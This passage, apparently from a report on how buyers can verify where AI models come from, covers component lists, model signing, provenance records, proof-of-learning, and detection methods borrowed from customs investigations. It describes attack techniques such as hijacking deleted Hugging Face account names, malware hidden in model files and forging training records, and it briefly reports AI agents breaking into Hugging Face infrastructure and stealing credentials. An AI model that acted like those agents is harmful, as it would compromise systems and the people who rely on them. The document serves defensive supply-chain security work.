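| Glimpse-400M, vision encoder | Glimpse Research | 1.3, hash e20b… | Parent unknown |
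| Discharge-120k, dataset | Northfield | 1.0, hash 5c38… | 120,000 letters written by Heron-70B, a model from Heron AI |
| Hosting | Cumulus | Not applicable | Runs all three models in Germany |

In CycloneDX, the part of the adapter's entry that records its descent would be only a few lines:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "letters-adapter",
  "version": "2.1",
  "pedigree": {
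    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "Tern-8B", "version": "4c1e" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Now suppose Northfield wants to pass the whole product off as its own. It renames Tern-8B and changes the list to match, but not very carefully.

| False or missing entry | The truth | Could the hospital catch it from the list alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model is "Northfield-8B", by Northfield | It is Tern-8B, renamed | Yes, if the adapter's entry still names Tern-8B |
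| Northfield-8B trained from scratch, with Discharge-120k as its only dataset | Only the adapter used that dataset | Yes, the dataset is far too small |
| No vision encoder; Northfield-8B accepts text only | The product uses Glimpse-400M | Yes, because the product accepts scans |
| Northfield's own license | Tern's license applies | No |
| Clinicians wrote the letters in Discharge-120k | Heron-70B wrote them | No |
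| Northfield runs its own servers | Cumulus runs the models | No |

The dataset is too small for Northfield to have trained a general-purpose language model from scratch. At 400 words each, 120,000 letters come to 48 million words, while developers train such models on trillions. The hash might also help, but only if the hospital looks it up. If Northfield only renamed the file, the hash will still match the one for Tern's public download, but changing a single weight would prevent the match.

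The hospital could catch only unintentional errors here. With another afternoon's work, Northfield could rename the base in the adapter's entry, invent a huge web dataset and describe the language model as able to read images. The list would then be consistent but false, and it would look more complete than the accurate one, which marks the vision encoder's parent as unknown.

### How complete real lists are

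The number of suppliers that produce even ordinary SBOMs is hard to estimate. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) cites one study that found 186 GitHub repositories providing them and another that extracted 78,612 distinct SBOMs from an archive of public code. Both figures come from open repositories, so they probably miss most of the SBOMs that commercial suppliers send privately to customers.

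More is known about the quality of these lists. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub's built-in tool to produce SBOMs for 10,000 popular, actively maintained repositories. None met all of NTIA's 2021 requirements, because the supplier information was missing. Whether versions and licenses appeared depended heavily on the programming language. The study also ran three other tools on the same repositories, and two of them, Syft and Trivy, often listed components without exact versions, which makes it hard to look up known flaws. Accuracy has been studied less than completeness, because checking it requires knowing what a program really contains. According to *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), several earlier accuracy tests used artificial projects, and one used 50 real ones.

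Governments have tried, with varying firmness, to increase the use of SBOMs. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how US policy has changed. US agencies had to collect security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs, until a January 2026 memo replaced the attestation mandate with each agency's own judgment of risk. The Commerce Department proposed that carmakers and importers file component lists under its rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, but settled for records it could request later. The requirements are clearly firmer for medical devices. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for internet-capable devices have had to provide an SBOM, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse an application over a poor one. However, a tool that only summarizes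 letters may not count as a medical device. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. It is unclear how much these mandates have increased uptake, because counts of public SBOMs don't separate their effect from the general growth of the practice.

In the largest measurement of AI component lists, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's generator to make lists from the public pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the lists are, because 20 of the points, before penalties, came from structural fields such as a serial number, which every list had.

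| Field | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Almost every list had a description, but nearly all of the descriptions were placeholders. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 lists. Some model cards surely discuss both, so these gaps probably reflect the generator more than the model pages. Erfan and colleagues did not tally whether the lists named a parent model. Many of the top scores went to quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models, so a high score is poor evidence that a list identifies where a model came from.

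Suppliers who want to fill in the list properly may also have less information than they once did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### The list is the supplier's own word

The main objection to relying on this list is that the supplier writes it and nobody has to check it. CISA excluded the accuracy and completeness of SBOM data from the scope of its minimum elements. A digital signature shows that a list has not changed since its author signed it, but the list may have been wrong when it was signed.

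A false list can leave the buyer worse off than no list. CISA wants recipients to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the flawed component isn't on their list. If researchers discovered a backdoor in Tern-8B, the hospital would search Northfield's laundered list, find no Tern-8B, and wrongly conclude that the backdoor didn't affect it.

Still, a written list gives an investigator specific claims to test. If Northfield names Tern-8B, the investigator knows which weights to download and compare. If Northfield claims to have trained the model from scratch, one good match with somebody else's weights would refute that. The hospital can also hold Northfield to the list, especially if the contract requires it to be accurate. Morgan Lewis expects the voluntary G7 guidance to be used in contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules, and says it may affect the standard of care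 companies must meet.

If a customer had required the G7 elements for Composer 2, Cursor would have had to name Kimi, say that it was withholding the parent model's name, or give a false or evasive answer. Much undisclosed reuse seems to come from carelessness or convenience, so asking directly should reveal a good deal of it. Asking will help much less with a supplier who is willing to lie, because liability matters only if the buyer discovers the lie and the supplier can pay.

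### What the supplier was never told

An honest supplier can list only what its own suppliers disclosed. Northfield listed the vision encoder's parent as "unknown" because Glimpse Research never disclosed it, and when Northfield says Tern-8B was trained from scratch, it is only repeating Tern Labs' claim.

NTIA's 2021 minimum for component lists required only a program's direct components. CISA now asks for indirect ones too, and lets whoever writes the list link to suppliers' lists instead of copying them. Linking works only if those lists exist and the buyer can open them. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that even for ordinary software, GitHub's tool listed indirect components only when the direct component that relied on them had a version.

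Each intermediary can leave out part of a model's history. If five intermediaries stood between the developer and the hospital, and each independently passed on the full history 80% of the time, the hospital would receive it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Public model cards often omit a model's parentage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed more than 800,000 Hugging Face models and found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the model's pretraining. The remaining cards often named the original ancestor but not the direct parent. Based on a manual check of 500 cards, the paper estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models have no card at all. This seems to be the source of the figure Bin Adil and Aamir cite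 for models without documented parentage.

Skipping a generation can matter as much as omitting the parent. A list that gave only Qwen as the ancestor of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B would be true but would skip the DeepSeek model in between, so a Pentagon contracting officer checking for DeepSeek would find nothing. A buyer should therefore ask for each model's direct parent, then that parent's parent, and so on until the answer is "trained from scratch" or "unknown". If the answer is "unknown", the list should at least name the company that supplied the model, so the buyer knows whom to ask next.

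## Checking signatures and training records

A supplier can write anything in a component list, but cryptography can tie some of the list's claims to the files. Hashes let the hospital check that it has the files the list describes, and digital signatures let it check who vouches for them. It is much harder to check whether the signer is telling the truth about how the model was made.

### Hashes and signatures

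The hashes in a component list often come from the SHA-256 function, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight characters from `2cf24dba` to `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so the hospital can rely on a match.

But the hospital needs to know what hash to expect. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a recorded hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. An intruder who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

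A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. A program uses the private key to produce a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. The intruder can't sign the replacement without the private key.

Private keys can leak, however, and a thief can then sign malicious files, as happened in the SolarWinds attack cited in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a certificate that links a key to that account for a short time. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to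 old ones. Developers who monitor the log can notice if someone else signs files in their name.

### Signing a model step by step

Changing a model's configuration or tokenizer files can change what it does even if the weights stay the same. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) therefore covers all the files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describe how the accompanying software works:

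1. The program hashes every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard format for signed statements, called in-toto, and signs the whole statement.
4. It saves the result as a separate file, such as `model.sig`, which the developer publishes next to the model.

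To verify the model, the hospital gives the program the model, the signature file, the identity it expects and the login provider that vouches for that identity. The program checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the hospital's copy of each file, and compares the results with the manifest. Any mismatch makes verification fail. CoSAI recommends verifying right after download and again just before loading the model.

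The hospital has to get the signer's expected identity from a reliable source. For IBM's Granite models, it is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, according to IBM's *Signature verification*. If the hospital instead copied an identity from a convincing fake page, the fake model would pass the signature check.

### Who signs, and what a signature proves

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype for Kaggle, its data science site, that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face,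 which might bring signing to the largest hub too.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account vouched for the files, and that the files haven't changed since. It does not prove that the signer trained the model. NVIDIA's illustration of its "Signed" badge shows the badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Cursor could have put a valid signature on Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

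The account's owner may not have made the signature. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a registry signs uploads, a release pushed with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access, even though Sigstore's certificates are supposed to expire quickly. Signing also can't reveal changes made to a model before it was signed. NVIDIA signs just before publication, and CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and that signing. CoSAI recommends signing both when training ends and just before publication.

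Signatures let users check that a model is unaltered without trusting the hub. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models. Users of unsigned models had to trust the company's report or compare their files with older copies. Anyone using a model that its developer had signed outside Hugging Face could have checked the signature instead.

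### Names mistaken for identities

Most people who download a model check only its name. On Hugging Face, the name combines an account and a model, as in `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, an invented example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). The paper, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old address, and any program that still used that address would download it.

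If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that use its model stop working, which warns their owners. A transfer is more dangerous because it gives no such warning. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the `DentalAI` account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If an attacker then registers `DentalAI` and uploads a model with the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model.

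Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face whose original accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. After their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment, but they wrote that September that the underlying risk remained. They did not report any criminal use of the attack.

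A buyer can prevent this kind of swap by requesting the model by its commit hash as well as its name, or by keeping its own copy. A signature also helps if it comes from an identity outside the hub, because the attacker would need DentalAI's key or company login. Automatic signing by a hub might not help. If the hub let a stranger take over an old account name and signed models under that name, the stranger's model would carry a valid signature from "DentalAI".

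Criminals in 2026 mostly used simpler tricks. In May a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a nearly identical model card, and told users to run a script that stole passwords from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These numbers would have misled a buyer who treated popularity as a sign of authenticity. HiddenLayer thinks they were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns.

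A second campaign began in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and no model. The script ran if users had turned on a setting that lets a model's author run code on their machines. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. After the first accounts were removed, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

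### How the chain breaks

These cases involve impostors, but a developer's signature also stops matching a model after an honest conversion. Suppose Tern Labs signs Tern-8B, the language model inside LetterMate, and the model's weights have the hash `a91f…`. A volunteer called Pipit quantizes the model to 4 bits to shrink it from 16 gigabytes to about 5. This changes almost every byte, so the new file has a different hash, `c04d…`.

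If the hospital checks Pipit's file against Tern Labs' signature, verification fails, just as it would if somebody had planted a backdoor in the file. Pipit can sign the new file, and that signature will verify, but it proves only that Pipit vouches for `c04d…`. An ordinary OMS signature doesn't record where the file came from. Pipit could call the file "Tern-8B-Q4" or "Pipit-8B", and the signature would still be valid.

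Buyers have good reason to care who converted a model. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, in GGUF, the format volunteers use for versions of models that run on laptops. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models doesn't read. If the attacker had signed these files, the signatures would have verified.

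### Signing every step

To keep the chain unbroken, everyone who changes a model has to sign a statement that names the hash of the input, the operation and the hash of the output. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim, as opposed to an integrity claim, which covers only the finished files. Pipit's statement, in simplified in-toto form, might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "tern-8b-q4.gguf", "digest": { "sha256": "c04d…" } }
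  ],
  "predicateType": "model-conversion",
  "predicate": {
    "operation": "quantize to 4 bits",
    "tool": "llama.cpp, commit 9b2e",
    "input": { "name": "Tern-8B", "sha256": "a91f…" }
  }
}
```

The hospital can now match `a91f…` to the hash in Tern Labs' own signed statement. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches statements to files only by hash, so a renamed file still matches its statements. A merged model needs a statement that lists several inputs, and a fine-tuned model's statement should also list the training data.

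Pipit could still lie about the input. For a conversion, the hospital or an auditor can often check by downloading Tern-8B, running the same version of the same tool with the same settings, and comparing hashes. Quantization usually involves little or no randomness, so the hashes should match if Pipit told the truth. The comparison would also expose a program hidden at the end of the file. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly because small differences between processors change the result.

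SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, has the build system record how a file was made instead of relying on the developer to do so. This record, called build provenance, names the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow that produced the file. Sigstore has a separate project that produces these records for models on GitHub Actions or Google's cloud. Nesbitt describes an older solution from Linux, in which Debian builds its programs on its own machines and signs the results, so users don't depend on each volunteer's laptop. Similarly, a model hub could quantize signed models itself and sign the converted versions.

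The tools don't yet work well together. CoSAI places signature chaining at the second of three maturity levels, above signing single models, and says that OMS software support for provenance statements is planned. In a GitHub discussion, ralphbean asks whether a model's signature should also cover the hashes of its build record and component list. If it doesn't, an intermediary can remove either document without invalidating the signature.

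*Atlas* (2025), a framework from Intel, links training records to one another. Companies that train or modify models run a small program that signs a record of each step and submits it to a public log. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so changing an early record breaks every later link and can be detected.

Atlas also uses trusted hardware, which can sign some statements in place of the company. The processor runs a program in an isolated area of memory, hashes the program's code, and signs a report with a key that only the chip holds. If the report includes the input and output hashes, the hospital can confirm that a known conversion program turned `a91f…` into `c04d…` without trusting Pipit. A host could use the same method to show which weights it had loaded, which matters to buyers who never receive the files. The hospital would still have to trust the chip's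 manufacturer, and researchers have broken several trusted hardware systems. A large training run would need this protection on thousands of chips.

A launderer can get around these checks by starting a new chain of signed statements. Northfield could rename Tern-8B, change a few weights, and sign a statement that it had trained the result from scratch. Every later statement could be true and every hash could match, so the buyer would need evidence about the claimed training.

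### Proving how a model was trained

A developer who really trained a model can keep records that would be expensive to fake. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), these records include checkpoints saved at regular intervals, the training data, and the order in which the model saw it. A verifier picks some intervals, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If Wᵢ is the developer's checkpoint and Wᵢ′ is the verifier's, the verifier accepts the interval when

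distance(Wᵢ′, Wᵢ) < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small differences between processors. Forging a record is still possible, but the method aims to make it take at least as much computing as honest training, so that nobody gains by it.

Even an honest proof requires a lot of storage and computing. For an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 16 terabytes, and several times more with the other data needed to resume training exactly. For a trillion-weight model, the checkpoints alone would need about 2,000 terabytes at the same precision. Repeating 1% of the training costs about 1% of the original computing bill. The verifier also needs the training data, which many developers consider their most valuable secret.

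Checking intervals at random works poorly against laundering. A company that copied a model could fake a single interval leading from random weights to the copied ones, then honestly train the model further. If it recorded 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 50 at random, the verifier would have a 5% chance of picking the false one. The verifier should therefore always check the start of training and look for any interval in which the weights moved suspiciously far.

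A forger can respond by spreading out the jump. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how someone with only the final weights and the training data could try to fabricate the whole training history. The forger makes up the intermediate checkpoints and slightly alters the training examples so that each checkpoint seems to lead to the next. The first version of this attack, with randomly chosen checkpoints, stayed theoretical because the necessary alterations were too hard to find. A more practical version places the checkpoints close together, so that even a wrong one can fall within the verifier's tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also described the first version as unlikely to succeed, but presented other attacks that take less computation.

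*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) tries to prove which data went into a model. It measures the difference between the two checkpoints relative to how far the weights moved during the interval:

distance(Wᵢ′, Wᵢ) / distance(Wᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ)

This makes closely spaced fake checkpoints harder to pass off as real, since a small error is no longer accepted just because the step was small. Repeating training for every interval still takes too much computation, so the verifier first runs lighter checks on all of them. It plots how far the weights moved, looks for odd jumps in the model's error on test data, and checks whether each checkpoint has memorized the examples it was supposedly just trained on. It then repeats training for the intervals that look suspicious.

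Forgers might also try to swap the data in a genuine record, for example to hide text that another company's model wrote. They would need different examples that change the weights in almost the same way. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks don't match the original closely enough to fool a careful verifier, although better ones may be possible. This is encouraging for buyers who care about training data, but proof-of-learning is still vulnerable to the other attacks.

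All these schemes only work if the developer saved the right records during training and is willing to show them. Someone commissioning a new model can require both in the contract, and a developer under suspicion may open its records voluntarily, as the South Korean company Upstage did. The hospital is in a weaker position because it is buying a finished product through several intermediaries. Tern Labs has no contract with the hospital and little reason to hand over terabytes of checkpoints.

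## Looking for signs of relabeling with methods from customs investigations

A hospital that can't get Tern Labs' training records can still look for signs that somebody has relabeled a model. Customs investigators face a similar problem. Tariffs and import bans often depend on where goods come from, which gives exporters a reason to lie about it.

One method is transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. This is legal in itself, but it becomes evasion when somebody relabels, repackages or barely processes the goods there and then declares them as local products. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) puts the average US tariff on Chinese goods at nearly 50%, well above the rates for countries such as Vietnam, so a false label can save a lot of money. Export bans create the same incentive. Brookings' *China's transshipment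 of goods to the US* cites evidence that German goods sent through third countries fully made up for the fall in Germany's direct exports to Russia.

### Comparing trade records

Two countries normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. If the records disagree, somebody may have lied to one of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the gap between US and Chinese figures for China's exports to the United States had widened by $150 billion, and that Goldman Sachs attributed about $80 billion of this to tariff evasion. Half of that came from importers who lied about the type of goods to get a lower tariff, not about where the goods came from.

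Rerouting leaves a different pattern, in which a third country's imports from China rise together with its exports to the United States. *The China Wash* (Freund, 2025) screens for this pattern. It flags a product if the United States raised tariffs on it in 2018 and China's share of US imports then fell, while China's share of the third country's imports and the third country's share of US imports both rose. But Vietnamese factories and shoppers may also buy more Chinese goods for their own use, so a national surge can occur without rerouting.

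Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, tested how much this matters, using records of nearly every shipment into and out of Vietnam from 2018 to 2021. For each narrowly defined product and each quarter, they calculated

rerouted share = min(exports to the US, imports from China) / exports to the US

If a province imported $3 million of a certain switch from China and exported $10 million of the same switch to the United States, they counted 30% of the exports as rerouted. They ran the calculation for the whole country, for each province and for each firm, and the results for 2021 were far apart:

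| Where imports and exports had to match | Share of Vietnam's exports to the US counted as rerouted |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 18.2% |
| Within one province | 7.4% |
| Within one firm | 1.8% |

The national figure is too high because it can count unrelated imports and exports as rerouting. It did so with wool yarn, even though clothing makers in two provinces used most of the yarn that Vietnam imported from China, and a Swiss-owned factory in a third province spun most of the yarn that Vietnam exported to the United States. The firm-level figure is probably too low because it misses cases where one company imports goods and a neighboring company relabels them. Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the provincial figure.

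Vietnam's exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Rerouting accounted for 8.8% of that growth by the provincial measure and 21.1% by the national measure. Value that firms added in Vietnam accounted for 39.8%, and Chinese content in goods that did not count as rerouted accounted for 20.4%. To isolate the effect of the tariffs, the study compared products from China with the same products from other countries, before and after each tariff increase. The average tariff increase raised the rerouted share by 1.74 percentage points.

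Relabelers need few workers, so Iyoha and colleagues checked whether the flagged firms exported more per worker than other firms. They did, exporting $10,310 more per worker to the United States. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the flags are accurate. The study did not check its flags against proven cases, so its false positive rate is unknown.

Estimates for more recent years vary even more. The White House collected five, from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, in a report where it argues for tougher enforcement. The highest may include goods that factories really transformed on the way. The Commerce Department adapted the Vietnam method and estimated that $67 billion of Chinese goods reached the United States through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. In *Just passing through?*, Zou and Gong (2026) found that real manufacturing and relabeling both grew in Vietnam after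 the 2018 tariffs, and that much of what exporters newly bought from local suppliers contained Chinese parts or materials.

### Visiting the factory and testing the cotton

Investigators can use trade records to decide where to look, but they usually need evidence about a particular supplier to prove a case. In 2018 the pencil company Dixon Ticonderoga complained that a competitor, Royal Brush, was bringing Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices. A US customs attaché visited the Philippine supplier. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Royal Brush Mfg., Inc. v. United States* (2021), the attaché thought the factory could finish some pencils, but saw staff "making minor alterations or simply sharpening pencils" and packing Chinese ones into boxes labeled "Made in Philippines". After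 a second visit, customs calculated that the factory could not have made as many pencils as the United States had imported from it that year.

Customs ruled against Royal Brush after giving the company a copy of the report with the production figures and photographs removed and refusing to accept its evidence in reply. In *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that this violated due process. Because of that decision, customs reopened its investigation in a later case about glycine, a food additive. It accepted new evidence from both sides and reached the same conclusion as before, which the U.S. Court of International Trade upheld. A hospital has no such legal duty to its suppliers, but showing a supplier the evidence before accusing it is still sensible, because many suspicious details have innocent explanations.

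Laboratories can sometimes test the goods themselves. Atoms of the same element come in slightly different weights, called isotopes, and the mix in a cotton plant depends partly on the local rain and growing conditions. Laboratories report the mix relative to a standard:

δ = (heavy-to-light ratio in the sample) / (ratio in the standard) − 1

*Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Eckmann and Beussman, 2026) measured carbon, oxygen and hydrogen isotope ratios in eight cotton products. The oxygen δ value was 3.4% in a bolt of cloth and 2.2% in a gauze pad. Every pair of products differed in at least one element, while three shirts from the same package were indistinguishable. This was a small pilot study. Telling two fabrics apart is also easier than identifying where the cotton grew, which requires reference samples from many regions. The thread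 in each shirt differed from the cloth, so testing one part could mislead an investigator about the rest. AI products have the same problem. For example, LetterMate's vision encoder and language model come from different companies and need separate checks.

US customs uses isotope tests to look for cotton from Xinjiang, the Chinese region whose goods the United States presumes were made with forced labor. Fashion Dive reports that customs found such cotton in 15% of 86 garments and shoes collected between December 2022 and May 2023. A later study by two testing firms found it in 19% of a sample of merchandise, according to The Business of Fashion. Neither figure is a good estimate for all imports. Customs did not explain how it chose the items it tested, and BusinessLive (2023) quoted an official who said the tests were not yet routine.

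Customs also expects importers of suspect goods to document their whole supply chain, a standard few AI suppliers could meet today. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that sworn statements, redacted records and incomplete information about suppliers' suppliers are unlikely to satisfy the agency, and that missing information about a single supplier can lead it to deny a request to release goods.

### When processing gives goods a new origin

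Under US law, a product's country of origin can change through "substantial transformation". The Trade Agreements Act, which governs many federal purchases, treats goods with foreign materials as products of the country where those materials last became a new article with a different "name, character, or use". Sharpening Chinese pencils in the Philippines did not make them Philippine products, but making pencils there from wood and graphite might have met the test.

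U.S. Customs and Border Protection applies this test to software. Its ruling *U.S. Government Procurement; Title III, Trade Agreements Act of 1979* (2025) concerns an identity-checking program from the company Unifyia. A team in India had written 80% of the source code, the text that programmers write. Engineers in the United States designed the program, wrote the rest of the code, corrected errors and ran an automatic process that compiled the code, translating it into instructions a computer can run. Customs ruled that the last substantial transformation happened in the United States because compiling had changed the code's character and use. The ruling cites earlier ones that reached the same result for code written in China, Malaysia and Canada. The Canadian case also involved modified open-source code.

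Installing finished software is less likely to change a product's country of origin than programming it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2015) considered four ways of preparing an HP laptop for sale, and in all four its origin remained the country of assembly. In two notices about such cases, customs distinguished programming from downloading. Crowell & Moring's *Domestic Preferences* (2015) explains that downloading even the operating system was not enough to change the origin. But FreightWaves' *CBP determines country of origin for Ethernet devices* describes network switches that became American when their maker installed software developed in the United States, because they could not work as switches without it.

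These rulings don't settle the origin of a Chinese model that an American company has fine-tuned. The company could argue that the result has a new name and a new use, such as writing code or summarizing patient letters. It could also compare training to compiling, since both are largely automatic and produce something computers can run. The counterargument is that the base model already worked, whereas source code can't run until it is compiled. Changing the file format or brand name is more like the laptop download. A long training run such as Cursor's makes a stronger case for a new origin than either of those changes, but the law sets no percentage of added work at which origin changes. It is also unclear whether a model that customers reach only over the internet counts as an "article".

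Even a ruling that a model has a new legal origin would not help a hospital that wants to avoid a particular base model, because the model would still descend from the same weights.

### Clues in a model's files

An investigator who has a model's files can begin by counting its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so a relabeled copy usually has exactly as many as its parent. *Solar Open 2*, the model card for a model from the South Korean company Upstage, gives the count as 250,287,794,944. If Northfield offered "Northfield-250B" with exactly that many weights, the hospital should immediately compare it with Solar Open 2. A match only in the rounded figure, "250B", would be much weaker evidence of relabeling.

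A near match can also be informative. Solar Open 2 represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so adding 100 tokens to its vocabulary would add 409,600 weights to the table that stores those lists. If the model kept a separate table for its output, the total would be 819,200. A difference of exactly 409,600 or 819,200 weights would suggest that somebody had extended the vocabulary of an existing model.

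The configuration file gives more details to compare. Solar Open 2, for example, has 48 layers and 321 "experts" (sections of the network, only a few of which run for each token). The tokenizer file contains the vocabulary, which assigns a number to each piece of text. Two developers might independently choose a vocabulary of 196,608 entries because computers handle such sizes efficiently, but they would be very unlikely to choose the same entries in the same order.

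Even a complete match in these files shows only that somebody copied the design and the tokenizer, which developers often do openly. An investigator who compared only the architecture would wrongly flag Open LLaMA as a copy of Llama 2. The national figures for Vietnam contain a similar mistake, where the wool yarn counted as rerouted because the match was too loose.

Dates can rule out a suspected parent model more reliably than they can confirm one. A derivative can't be older than its parent, so a supplier can rule out a parent by producing reliably dated checkpoints from before that parent existed. A model released a few weeks after a candidate parent is suspicious if it would have taken months to train from scratch. But many unrelated models come out in any given month, and a company may fine-tune an old model as easily as a new one.

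Leftover names and documents are the easiest clues to understand and remove. A model ID revealed Composer 2's origin, and other traces can survive in license files, copyright notices or code comments. Upstage's license requires anyone who builds on Solar Open 2 to begin the new model's name with "Solar", display "Built with Solar" and include a copy of the license. A derivative that complies should have all three labels, but someone hiding its origin can delete them in minutes. Somebody could also add a false label to borrow a famous model's reputation or embarrass a competitor.

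Surface clues can also fail to show when one model really does derive from another. According to Solar Open 2's model card, 2.3% of its starting weights came from Upstage's earlier Solar Open 1, and the rest were random numbers. The older model has 102 billion weights and a different design, so comparing their sizes would not have revealed the connection, which buyers know about because Upstage disclosed it.

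### Could the supplier have trained it?

Investigators asked whether the Philippine factory could have made all those pencils. A buyer can ask the same about a model by estimating how much computing the claimed training would have needed. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active weights are only those used for a given token.

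Upstage states that Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active weights and trained on about 12 trillion tokens, using 2 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's B200 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The check goes as follows:

- Operations needed: 6 × 15 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴
- Chip time: 2 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 billion seconds
- Required speed: about 150 trillion operations per second on each chip

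NVIDIA rates the B200 at roughly 2,250 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training. Upstage's run needed about 7% of that, so its claim is easily feasible. The 7% figure is low partly because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work and because chips lose time waiting for data and recovering from failures.

If Upstage had claimed the same training with only 50,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have needed to perform about 6,000 trillion operations per second. That is more than twice the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic and also above its 8-bit rating of roughly 4,500 trillion. The chip can go faster with 4-bit arithmetic, but it would have to sustain about two thirds of that maximum throughout the run, which would be highly unusual. The buyer should ask whether one of the numbers is wrong or the training started from someone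 else's weights.

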